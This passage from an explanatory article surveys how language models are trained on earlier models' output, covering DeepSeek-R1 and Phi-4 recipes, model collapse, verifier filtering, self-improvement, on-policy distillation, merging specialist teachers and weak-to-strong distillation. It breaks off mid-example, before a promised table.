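Errors could also build up from level to level. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on the simplest questions and each harder question needs two correct sub-answers. Accuracy falls to 90% at the next level, then to 81%, 66% and 44%, unless a later step catches the mistakes.

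### How developers use the cycle in language models

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the clearest documented example of how developers train reasoning models. DeepSeek first applied RL to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero. This model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. To train R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the first training data included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected.

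DeepSeek then ran another round of RL and used the resulting checkpoint for rejection sampling. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. The company added about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, answering factual questions and translation, trained on the full set, and finished with more RL.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company also used an internal version of R1 to improve its general-purpose model, V3. R1 generated reasoning data, which DeepSeek used to train specialist models. DeepSeek then applied rejection sampling to those models' answers to get accurate, concise training examples for V3. For tasks such as creative writing, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and people checked them. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed recipes similar to R1's. None of these accounts shows how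 much the filtered samples contributed on their own, because the developers combined them with RL.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, its teacher, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, but not on most other tests.

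| Benchmark | What it tests | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Several parts of the Phi-4 recipe went beyond copying. For questions without reliable answers, the developers generated several answers and took the most common one as correct. They discarded questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were completely inconsistent. They ran generated code against tests. They also searched for single tokens that strongly affected whether a solution would succeed. They had a model complete the same partial solution many times, before and after adding each candidate token, and compared how often it reached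 the right answer. In one GPT-4o solution, some tokens changed the chance of success by 20 percentage points or more. The developers trained Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success.

The mathematics result is probably not due to leaked test questions, because Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the American AMC contests of November 2024, which took place after the developers collected their training data. But GPT-4o was far from its only source, as the developers also collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from websites and existing datasets. They found human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

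The factual results are much weaker. Abdin and colleagues separately trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data. It scored 12.1 points higher than the earlier Phi-3 on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A verifier can pick out a correct proof from many attempts, but checking doesn't supply facts that the training text never mentions. Phi-4's very low SimpleQA score may also partly reflect training against hallucination, which can lead a model to decline questions it would otherwise guess at.

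Since then, training on the output of earlier models has become common. OpenAI emphasised its use of synthetic data when it released GPT-5 in 2025. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) is an openly available collection of 191 billion tokens of synthetic science and mathematics text, at levels from high school to professional. Its developers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on it from scratch, and these did much better on science benchmarks than models trained on Cosmopedia, an older synthetic collection. Because both collections are synthetic, the comparison doesn't show that synthetic text is better than human writing.

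### Repetition without checking

If developers train each generation on unchecked output from the last, the models can get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. The models first lose rare material from the original data. Later, their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to that data.

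Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 1,000 covers a rare subject, and the next generation trains on 1,000 texts sampled from the model. The chance that none of them covers the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the subject disappears, later generations cannot recover it without outside data. Further error is added if the network cannot represent the data exactly or if training does not find the best fit.

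In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a dataset as large as the original, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 34 on real text. Later generations did worse by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

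In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that developers rarely throw away old data. They trained successive small language models on children's stories. Prediction error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. Models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

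They also explain the difference mathematically, using linear regression. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, generation *i* contributes only about 1/*i* of the total, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². These additions never sum to more than about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first model's error. If the dataset grows but is always fully synthetic, the additions shrink only as 1/*i*, and the total keeps rising slowly.

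| Generation | Same-size replacement | Growing synthetic replacement | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The table gives approximate error relative to the first model. The experimental results fit the theory imperfectly. With a generator of face images, keeping all the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in the language experiments were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Low-temperature sampling made the replacement runs deteriorate faster. Low temperature also helped the chess models outplay their teachers, so a developer may have to choose between a more accurate student now and more varied training data for the next one.

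More recent findings about how much real data is enough seem to disagree, but they can both be true. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data fully replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. A small amount of real data may prevent errors from growing without limit, while a small amount of bad synthetic data prevents them from shrinking towards zero. Keeping old data is therefore a way to avoid decline, but a developer who wants each generation to be better needs something more.

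### Repetition with checking

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the effect of filtering each generation's output with an outside verifier. They prove that in linear regression, filtering can improve the model at first because it removes random error. But over many rounds, the model converges on what the verifier treats as correct, even if that is wrong.

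Progress can reverse as the cycle repeats. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's judgements centre on 9, and the model starts at 12. If each round halves the model's distance from 9, it moves to 10.5, 9.75, 9.4 and on towards 9. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then 0.25, but then rises to 0.6 and on towards 1. The model ends up better than it began, but the developer would have done best to stop after the second round. A stricter verifier moves the model towards 9 faster but does not change where it ends up.

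Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in larger models. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic tenth of its own images, selected by a verifier network trained on up to 60,000 real digits. With the strongest verifier, the generator reached 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed, and without a verifier the images deteriorated badly.

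They also had a 135-million-parameter language model summarise news articles for 15 rounds, keeping the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the same model without filtering made no lasting progress. In both experiments the verifier had access to real data that the model had not trained on, and its choices passed some of that information to the model. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites other studies in which a verified part of a synthetic dataset worked better than the whole, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

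### When the model checks its own answers

Without an outside verifier, the cycle can still work if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Such a gap is plausible, since checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less skill than solving one.

By the odds rule from earlier, if a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, one round of filtering doubles the odds of a right answer, which raises accuracy from 20% to 33%. If it accepts 60% of both, filtering doesn't change accuracy. Filtering also helps less when the model makes the same mistakes in checking as in answering. A model that has learned a false formula may use it both to solve a problem and to approve the solution.

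The gap is not always there. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap's size depends on how hard the problem is and how capable the generator and verifier are. Models tend to favour their own output, and their answers can get worse when they try to correct themselves without outside feedback. In programming, a model's checks remove faulty code but can also remove useful variety.

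Even when a model is better at checking answers than producing them, training may narrow that gap. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes improvement as fastest when the gap is wide and slower as it narrows. Progress can stop before the gap closes completely.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this on puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without the correct answers. A 1-billion-parameter model often changed right answers into wrong ones. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback and came closer to the results of training with correct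 answers. Size can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. A short program could check any solution to these puzzles exactly, so a developer could get the 4-billion-parameter model past at least part of this limit by using such a program as the verifier.

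## How can a student trained on its own answers pass its teachers?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes, so the student can learn even from failed attempts, whereas a model learns nothing from a verifier on a problem it never solves. The basic method of on-policy distillation mostly brings students level with their teachers. Researchers have got some students further by exaggerating the teacher's scores, merging several teachers, or selecting which of the teacher's corrections to follow.

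### Practice with mistakes

If a student that has only copied teacher text goes wrong on 1% of steps, it will make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After a mistake, it has to continue a kind of text it has rarely seen, so further mistakes become more likely. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text the student wrote. Zhang connects this to DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learner acts and an expert then gives feedback on the situations the learner reached. But the teacher has to score text it would not have written, and its probabilities may be less reliable there.

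The student's training minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which is the average of log(student/teacher) over text the student writes. In the tea example, the ordinary KL divergence was 0.26 and the reverse one is 0.28. The largest term in the ordinary version comes from "mug", which the student uses too rarely, while the largest in the reverse version comes from "bowl", which it uses too often. Reverse KL is therefore good at stopping a student from writing what its teacher wouldn't, but less good at teaching it to write text it never produces.

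Reversing the sign gives log(teacher/student), the teacher's score for each token. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Developers usually credit a token only with its own score and ignore how it affects the scores of later tokens.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this objective is a special case of RL. RL for language models often maximises

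average reward − β × KL(student ‖ reference)

The reference model is usually the student as it was before RL, and β sets how strongly the second term holds the student near it. On-policy distillation maximises the average, over the student's own answers, of

log teacher − log student

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Subtracting the same quantity from both terms changes nothing, so we can bring in any reference model:

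(log teacher − log reference) − (log student − log reference)

The first bracket is log(teacher/reference), and the average of the second is KL(student ‖ reference). On-policy distillation is therefore RL with log(teacher/reference) as the reward and β equal to 1.

This reward is the teacher's policy shift. It is positive for tokens the teacher's training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. If RL turned the reference model into the teacher, the shift also reflects what that RL rewarded. For a model that has fully optimised the RL objective above, the shift equals the original reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. The student can therefore learn from the rewards the teacher was trained on without access to the verifier that gave them, and it gets a reward for each token instead of one per answer.

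### Going further in the teacher's direction

Plain distillation gives the reward and the KL term equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ. The ideal student then satisfies

log student = log teacher + (λ − 1) × (log teacher − log reference)

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and between 0 and 1 it ends up between the reference model and the teacher. Above 1 it continues past the teacher in the direction in which the teacher's training moved. The researchers call this reward extrapolation, and the method ExOPD.

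For example, a reference model might pick each of two next steps 50% of the time, and RL might raise the teacher's probability of picking the first to 80%, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. At λ = 1.5 the student's odds are 4¹·⁵, or 8:1, so it picks the first step about 89% of the time. The student is therefore more reliable than its teacher if the first step is right, but makes the teacher's mistake more often if it is wrong.

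Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature would have had the same effect here, but only because the reference model gave the options equal probability. If the reference model gave the first step 90% and RL cut this to 80%, lowering the temperature to 1/1.5 would raise it back to 89%. Extrapolation at λ = 1.5 would cut it further, to 73%, because it extends the change RL made even when the teacher still gives the step a high probability.

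To test this, the researchers used RL to make two specialists from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model, training one on 57,000 difficult mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. They distilled each specialist back into the original Qwen3-4B in 50 training steps, trying values of λ up to 1.5. The best value on the test benchmarks was 1.25, while 1.5 sometimes made training unstable. They then kept λ at 1.25 and distilled both specialists into a single student. With the same value, they also distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into each of two small students.

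| Experiment | Student before | Teacher | Plain distillation | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one same-size teacher | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming, one same-size teacher | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, both specialists merged | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| Programming, both specialists merged | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics, 30B teacher and 4B student | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
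| Mathematics, 30B teacher and 1.7B student | 8.8 | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The same-size students passed their teachers by one or two points. The merged student beat both specialists on all seven benchmarks, which no other method in the comparison did. To check whether the mathematics teacher had stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of RL. This brought its score to 46.9, still below the student's 48.0.

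Much longer RL helped more than extrapolation, however. When the researchers trained the mathematics teacher for 1,200 steps instead of 500, it reached 51.9, and extrapolation added only 0.3 points, though it still added 1.2 in programming. So in mathematics, extrapolation seems to have provided part of the gain from more RL with less compute. The extrapolated students also wrote longer answers, and some of their lead may come from the extra thinking.

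The smaller students improved too but stayed far behind the 30B teacher. Each smaller student's reference model was its own starting version, so log(teacher/reference) mixed the effect of RL on the teacher with every other difference between a large model and a small one. In another test, Yang and colleagues used the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference, and the student's scores rose further. This requires access to that earlier checkpoint. Yang and colleagues did not test teachers smaller than their students, though smaller teachers can also be useful.

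Extrapolation can also backfire. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, tried it on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with three teachers. It helped with the two Qwen teachers but lowered the score from 50.7% to 44.4% with the third, from Xiaomi's MiMo family.

### Merging specialists into one model

Large developers mainly use on-policy distillation to combine teachers. When they train one model on many skills, improving one skill can damage another. They can avoid this by copying the model, training each copy on one skill, and then training a single student on prompts from each field with that field's specialist as its teacher.

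Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a 309-billion-parameter model. Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as web search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety. It scored each of the student's tokens by the log of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's and, by default, added a reward for the whole answer. Xiaomi suggests that the merged student could then be trained into better specialist teachers for the next round.

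The merged student outscored its best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks, but on three of those eight the best "teacher" was the student's own earlier version. On the seven benchmarks where a specialist was better than that earlier version, the student passed the specialist on five, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, for example, it scored 94.1 and the specialist 93.9. It fell well short of the specialist on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where it improved from 42.5 to 45.4 but the specialist scored 51.7. Xiaomi also rewarded whole answers during training, so the small leads may not come from distillation at all.

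DeepSeek (2026) merged more than ten teachers to make DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. This merging replaced the stage in which DeepSeek's previous model practised many skills together by RL. DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just for the token the student wrote. If the student writes "bowl", a negative score for that token alone makes "bowl" less likely without favouring "cup" or "mug" as the replacement. Single-token scores are also noisy, and DeepSeek found that they often made training unstable. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing all the probabilities from every teacher would take too much memory. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

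Solar Open 2 had twelve teachers. Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also merge specialists in this way, as Liang, Qu and colleagues note in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

Liang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, studied a harder case, in which the specialists had changed a great deal since splitting from the student. They started from a 35-billion-parameter model and trained six specialists, first on many example answers and then with RL. The specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields, compared with 70.10 for the starting model. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30.0% of that gain and made the student worse than before on business tasks that required tools. The researchers' full method recovered 97.0%.

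They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The figures below are for the method's main stage, before a short final stage focused on the student's weakest field.

| Version of the method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Main stage, complete | 91.3% |
| Random questions, not ones that the specialist solves and the student fails | 77.4% |
| Student starts from its own weights, not an average of its own and the specialists' | 71.4% |
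| No frozen copy of the starting student as an extra teacher | 60.8% |
| Every token counts equally, so fields with long answers dominate | 60.7% |

Averaging the weights helped because it brought the student's likely next tokens closer to the specialists', which made it easier for the student to learn from the specialists' scores. The frozen copy kept the student from drifting too far from where it started.

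The finished student outscored only one of the six specialists, the one in perception, by 62.90 to 61.63. Before the final stage it had also been slightly ahead in business understanding and domain reasoning, but it lost those leads while catching up in general reasoning. The 97.0% is an average, so the surplus in perception offsets shortfalls elsewhere. If the student had only equalled the perception specialist, the figure would be about 91%, which is still nearly all the skill of six specialists in one model of the same size. Many of the benchmarks are private, but in a second test with public models and data, the method recovered 97.5% of the gain from five specialists.

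### Choosing which corrections to follow

Plain on-policy distillation changes the student most at the tokens where it differs most from its teacher, and these often don't determine whether an answer is right. In about 8,000 answers to mathematics problems, Fang and colleagues found that the differences were 3.5 times as large at tokens of style, such as linking phrases and formatting, as at mathematical tokens. Much of the training therefore teaches the student to imitate its teacher's style.

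*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to decide how much each of the teacher's corrections should count. The student writes several answers to each problem, and the verifier marks them. The training program uses the marks to estimate how the student's weights should change to make right answers more likely. It then compares this change with the one each correction would cause. A correction counts for more if the two changes point in the same direction and less if they conflict.

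On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained in this way improved from 22.6 to 35.0, slightly above its 4-billion-parameter teacher's 34.1. Plain distillation raised the student only to 25.3, and adding a reward for right answers to the distillation score, much as Xiaomi does, raised it only to 25.6. The gain therefore seems to come from using the verifier to choose among the teacher's corrections. In programming, the student improved to 48.4 but remained below the teacher's 52.7.

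The student's win in mathematics is fragile, because it beat its teacher at only one of the five settings the researchers tried for how strongly the weights could vary. At the other four, it scored between 27.8 and 33.1. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint for each method by its score on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the results. They chose checkpoints the same way in their test with a same-size teacher, but there the student won on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.8 to the teacher's 55.2. Since that teacher had already had extensive RL, this is better evidence that the method can add something.

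Fang and colleagues' method works without a verifier. It sets the strength of each update by the student's policy shift, which is how far the student's probabilities have moved since pretraining. One of their students had become much more likely to write words such as "suppose", "try" and "strategy", which often begin a useful line of reasoning. The method strengthens such changes only where the teacher's score points in the same direction, and it recalculates the shift as the student learns.

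With this method, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.11% on six mathematics benchmarks, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.82%. The student had started at 37.03%, and plain distillation took it to 65.74%. It beat the teacher on four of the six benchmarks but lost on the newest, AIME 2026, by 67.5% to 72.3%. The teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student does more computation per token. In the four other pairings, with students of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, the student stayed below its teacher.

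The teacher was still essential. When the researchers removed its veto in a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student's answers shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens and it scored zero on every benchmark. A plausible reading is that the 8-billion-parameter student already had much of the ability it showed, and the teacher mainly kept training from reinforcing the wrong behavior.

### Losses outside the training tasks

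These scores come mostly from the kinds of task that the students practised. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at other kinds of task in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used RL to train three mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B, each on a different dataset, and then distilled them back into the original model, one at a time and in combinations.

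On familiar kinds of problem, students with a single teacher reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, these students scored 8.6 percentage points below the model they had started from. Their teachers had fallen by 11.4 points, so distillation passed on only part of the decline. Merging several specialists left scores on the harder problems 11.2 points below the original model's, while training one model on all the datasets by RL left them 15.7 points below. This supports the developers' preference for merging.

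The teachers weren't the only cause of the damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also used a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, which outperformed the student on most tests, including the harder ones. Its students came within a point of its score on familiar problems but ended up 3.0 points below their starting level on harder ones.

The researchers' method of sorting the benchmarks probably exaggerates these losses. They counted a benchmark as familiar if all three RL specialists had kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. The "harder" group therefore contains only benchmarks on which at least one specialist had already fallen to 97% or less of that score.

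A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, used RL to train a teacher on problems with 11 to 14 steps, and distilled the teacher into the original model. On problems with 11 to 14 steps, the student's gain was 93–96% of the teacher's. On problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had practised, it was only 76–86%. The student had learned less of the teacher's skill than its scores on the practised range suggested.

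Students also had trouble using two merged skills together, a problem a developer would miss by testing each skill separately. One student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another, and improved at both. On programming tasks that involved long documents, it scored 44, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, the merged students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

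Broader training data helped a great deal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept the 32-billion-parameter teacher but replaced a tenth of the school-level mathematics problems with ones from a more varied collection. The student then beat its starting version on all five mathematics benchmarks. Given eight attempts per problem, it matched the teacher on two AIME competitions and scored 100 to the teacher's 95 on another competition set. The companies that merge specialists train on a far wider range of tasks than these experiments, so their models may lose less.

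## Can a weaker predecessor help a stronger successor?

A developer building its largest model yet has no stronger teacher to distill. Its best existing model is smaller than the next one, and plain on-policy distillation mostly brings a student up to its teacher's level. But the predecessor may have learned things that the successor would otherwise have to relearn with more compute.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

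Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with safety in mind. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so the researchers used a weak model to stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on a task's correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the large model could do at best, they also trained it on the correct answers. The share of the performance gap recovered was

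(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it rarely recovered more than 20%. On the language tasks, the labels mainly had to bring out ability that GPT-4 had already gained in pretraining.

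*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory that followed. A student can correct its teacher's labels when the two models represent the data differently, but it can also overfit the teacher's errors. As in self-distillation, scattered errors tend to disappear if the student treats similar examples alike.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a bound on the student's error:

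student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The bound applies to squared error, when the student picks the closest fit to the teacher's labels from a convex family of functions that includes the true function. In a convex family, the average of any two members is also a member. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher's labels by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The gain comes from labels the student cannot fit. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has no guaranteed gain, and it will copy any mistake that follows a simple, consistent rule.

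### Weaker teachers in pretraining

Burns and colleagues started from pretrained students, but Lu and Liu tested weak teachers during pretraining itself, when the student has no knowledge of its own. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes and six amounts of text, and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student that trained on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher they tried six values of α, the weight on matching the teacher, and reported the best result. The table shows how much the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks differed from that of the same student trained without a teacher.

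| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

These are relative gains, so an increase of 1.3% is only about half a percentage point, and 4.3% is about 1.7 points.

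The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student, even though it had less than half the student's parameters and had trained on less text. With only 10 billion tokens of training, the 0.7B and 1.7B teachers made the student worse at everything the researchers measured. More training made the 8B teacher less useful, which is an example of the capacity gap. It raised the student's accuracy by 4.3% after 30 billion tokens but by only 2.8% after 300 billion. A teacher of the student's own size, also trained on 300 billion tokens, raised it by 4.3%.

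The smallest gains are uncertain because accuracy was the noisiest measure and the researchers chose α using the same scores they reported, which biases the results in every teacher's favor. The 1.3% figure still held when they chose a single α for each teacher across all their tests.

A weak teacher helped only when it had little weight in the student's training. At α = 0.2, the 0.7B teacher with 30 billion tokens gave the 1.3% gain, but at α = 1, where the student learned only from the teacher, accuracy fell by 4.5%. Learning only from the weakest teacher raised the student's perplexity by 69% on text like its training data and more than doubled it on other text.

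To find the reason, Lu and Liu examined about 500,000 tokens. For each one, they checked whether the correct token was among the teacher's ten most likely predictions, and whether it was among those of a student trained without a teacher.

| Correct token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Effect of distillation on the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | about 68% | almost none |
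| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Ordinary student only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

A low α limits the damage on tokens where the teacher is wrong and the student would have been right. But on these rough figures, the gains and losses in the two middle rows nearly cancel, and most of the overall improvement comes from tokens that both models found hard. Some of the contrast between the middle rows would appear with any second model, because those rows contain tokens on which the ordinary student happened to do unusually badly or well.

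The runs with an 8B student are the most relevant to a developer moving to a larger model. When teacher and student both trained on 50 billion tokens, a 3.8B teacher raised the 8B student's accuracy by 1.8% and improved its predictions of unfamiliar text by 4.8%, but made its predictions of familiar text 0.6% worse. A 0.7B teacher lowered the 8B student's accuracy by 0.3%. Small teachers also helped less when training was longer. With 300 billion tokens for every model and α fixed at 0.2, the 0.7B teacher improved a 1.7B student's accuracy by only 0.3%.

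### Passing on what the teacher's training changed

In pretraining, the student learns mostly from real text, so it can surpass a weak teacher. Plain on-policy distillation trains the student only to match its teacher, so a student that has become better than its teacher can reduce its loss by getting worse.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which on-policy distillation from a weaker teacher made a stronger student worse. The 7-billion-parameter student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 56.7% to about 50%. Its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%.

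Adding a verifier's reward doesn't fully solve the problem. If training rewards both correct answers and resemblance to the teacher, the student learns a compromise between the two goals wherever they conflict.

But the same small teacher had improved enormously through RL, from 28.5% to 51.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore passed on only its policy shift, the change that RL had made. The ideal student satisfies

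log student = log starting student + s × (log teacher − log reference)

up to a constant, where s sets the strength of the shift. In the extrapolation method described earlier, the shift started from the teacher. Here it starts from the student, so the student keeps what it already does better.

Suppose RL raised the teacher's probability of taking a certain step from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by four. A stronger student already takes that step 90% of the time. Matching the teacher would lower this to 80%. Adding the teacher's shift at s = 1 instead multiplies the student's odds by four, from 9:1 to 36:1, which raises its probability to 97%. The student will also follow the shift where the teacher learned something wrong from RL, because this method does not check the student's answers.

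Feng and colleagues' method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), uses the shift as a reward for each token and penalises the student for moving too far from its starting point. It raised the 7B student's score from 56.7% to 63.1%. A 4B student that began at 72.5%, far above the teacher, reached 77.6%.

The reward is reliable only on text to which the two small models assign trustworthy probabilities. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on the first 6,000, probably because those probabilities were less trustworthy later in a long answer. The best penalty also varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not always mean a better student.

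In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim at the same ideal student with a different method, W2S-OPD. It adds the difference between two weak models' logits to the logits of a frozen copy of the starting student. This produces a stand-in teacher, which the student matches by on-policy distillation.

They used RL to train 4B specialists in mathematics and programming, then taught an 8B student for 100 steps.

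| Average score | Student before | 4B specialist | Plain on-policy distillation | W2S-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| Programming | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 60.9 |

The student outperformed its teacher in mathematics but not in programming. Yu and colleagues did not try the usual method of running RL directly on the larger 8B student, so these results don't show whether the transfer works better.

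The weak pair need not include a model trained by RL. When Yu and colleagues used the difference between ordinary 4B and 0.6B models, the 8B student's mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 23.0, although both models were weaker than the student. The difference between the two models presumably reflects some of what a model gains from being larger. A pair closer in size, 4B and 1.7B, raised the score only to 21.7. A developer with several sizes of an old model could try this without training another teacher, but the gain was much smaller than with an RL specialist.

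### Rescaling the student's own updates

Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD can pass on only what the weak teacher's shift contains. On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), from Park and colleagues, instead trains the student on the verifier's feedback and uses the teacher's shift only to decide which part of each update to enlarge.

Consider a point in a mathematics problem where the student could factor an expression, expand it or guess. It factors, and the verifier accepts the final answer. OPRD then works as follows:

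1. Compute the ordinary RL update for the three logits, called *g*. With a reward weight of 1, this is 1 minus the student's probability for the chosen option and 0 minus its probability for each of the others.
2. Compare the teacher with its reference model. Suppose RL raised the teacher's probability of factoring from one-third to two-thirds and cut the other two from one-third to one-sixth each. Take the logarithms of these changes and subtract their average, which leaves +0.92, −0.46 and −0.46.
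3. Scale these numbers to a total length of 1, giving the direction *d* = (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). The size of the teacher's shift no longer matters.
4. Multiply *g* and *d* entry by entry and add the results. The sum, *u*, is 0.49 and measures how far the student's update points along the teacher's direction.
5. Split *g* into the part along the teacher's direction, *u* × *d*, and the rest. Multiply the first part by 1 + λ, leave the rest alone and add them together again.

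The table uses λ = 0.5, the researchers' usual setting.

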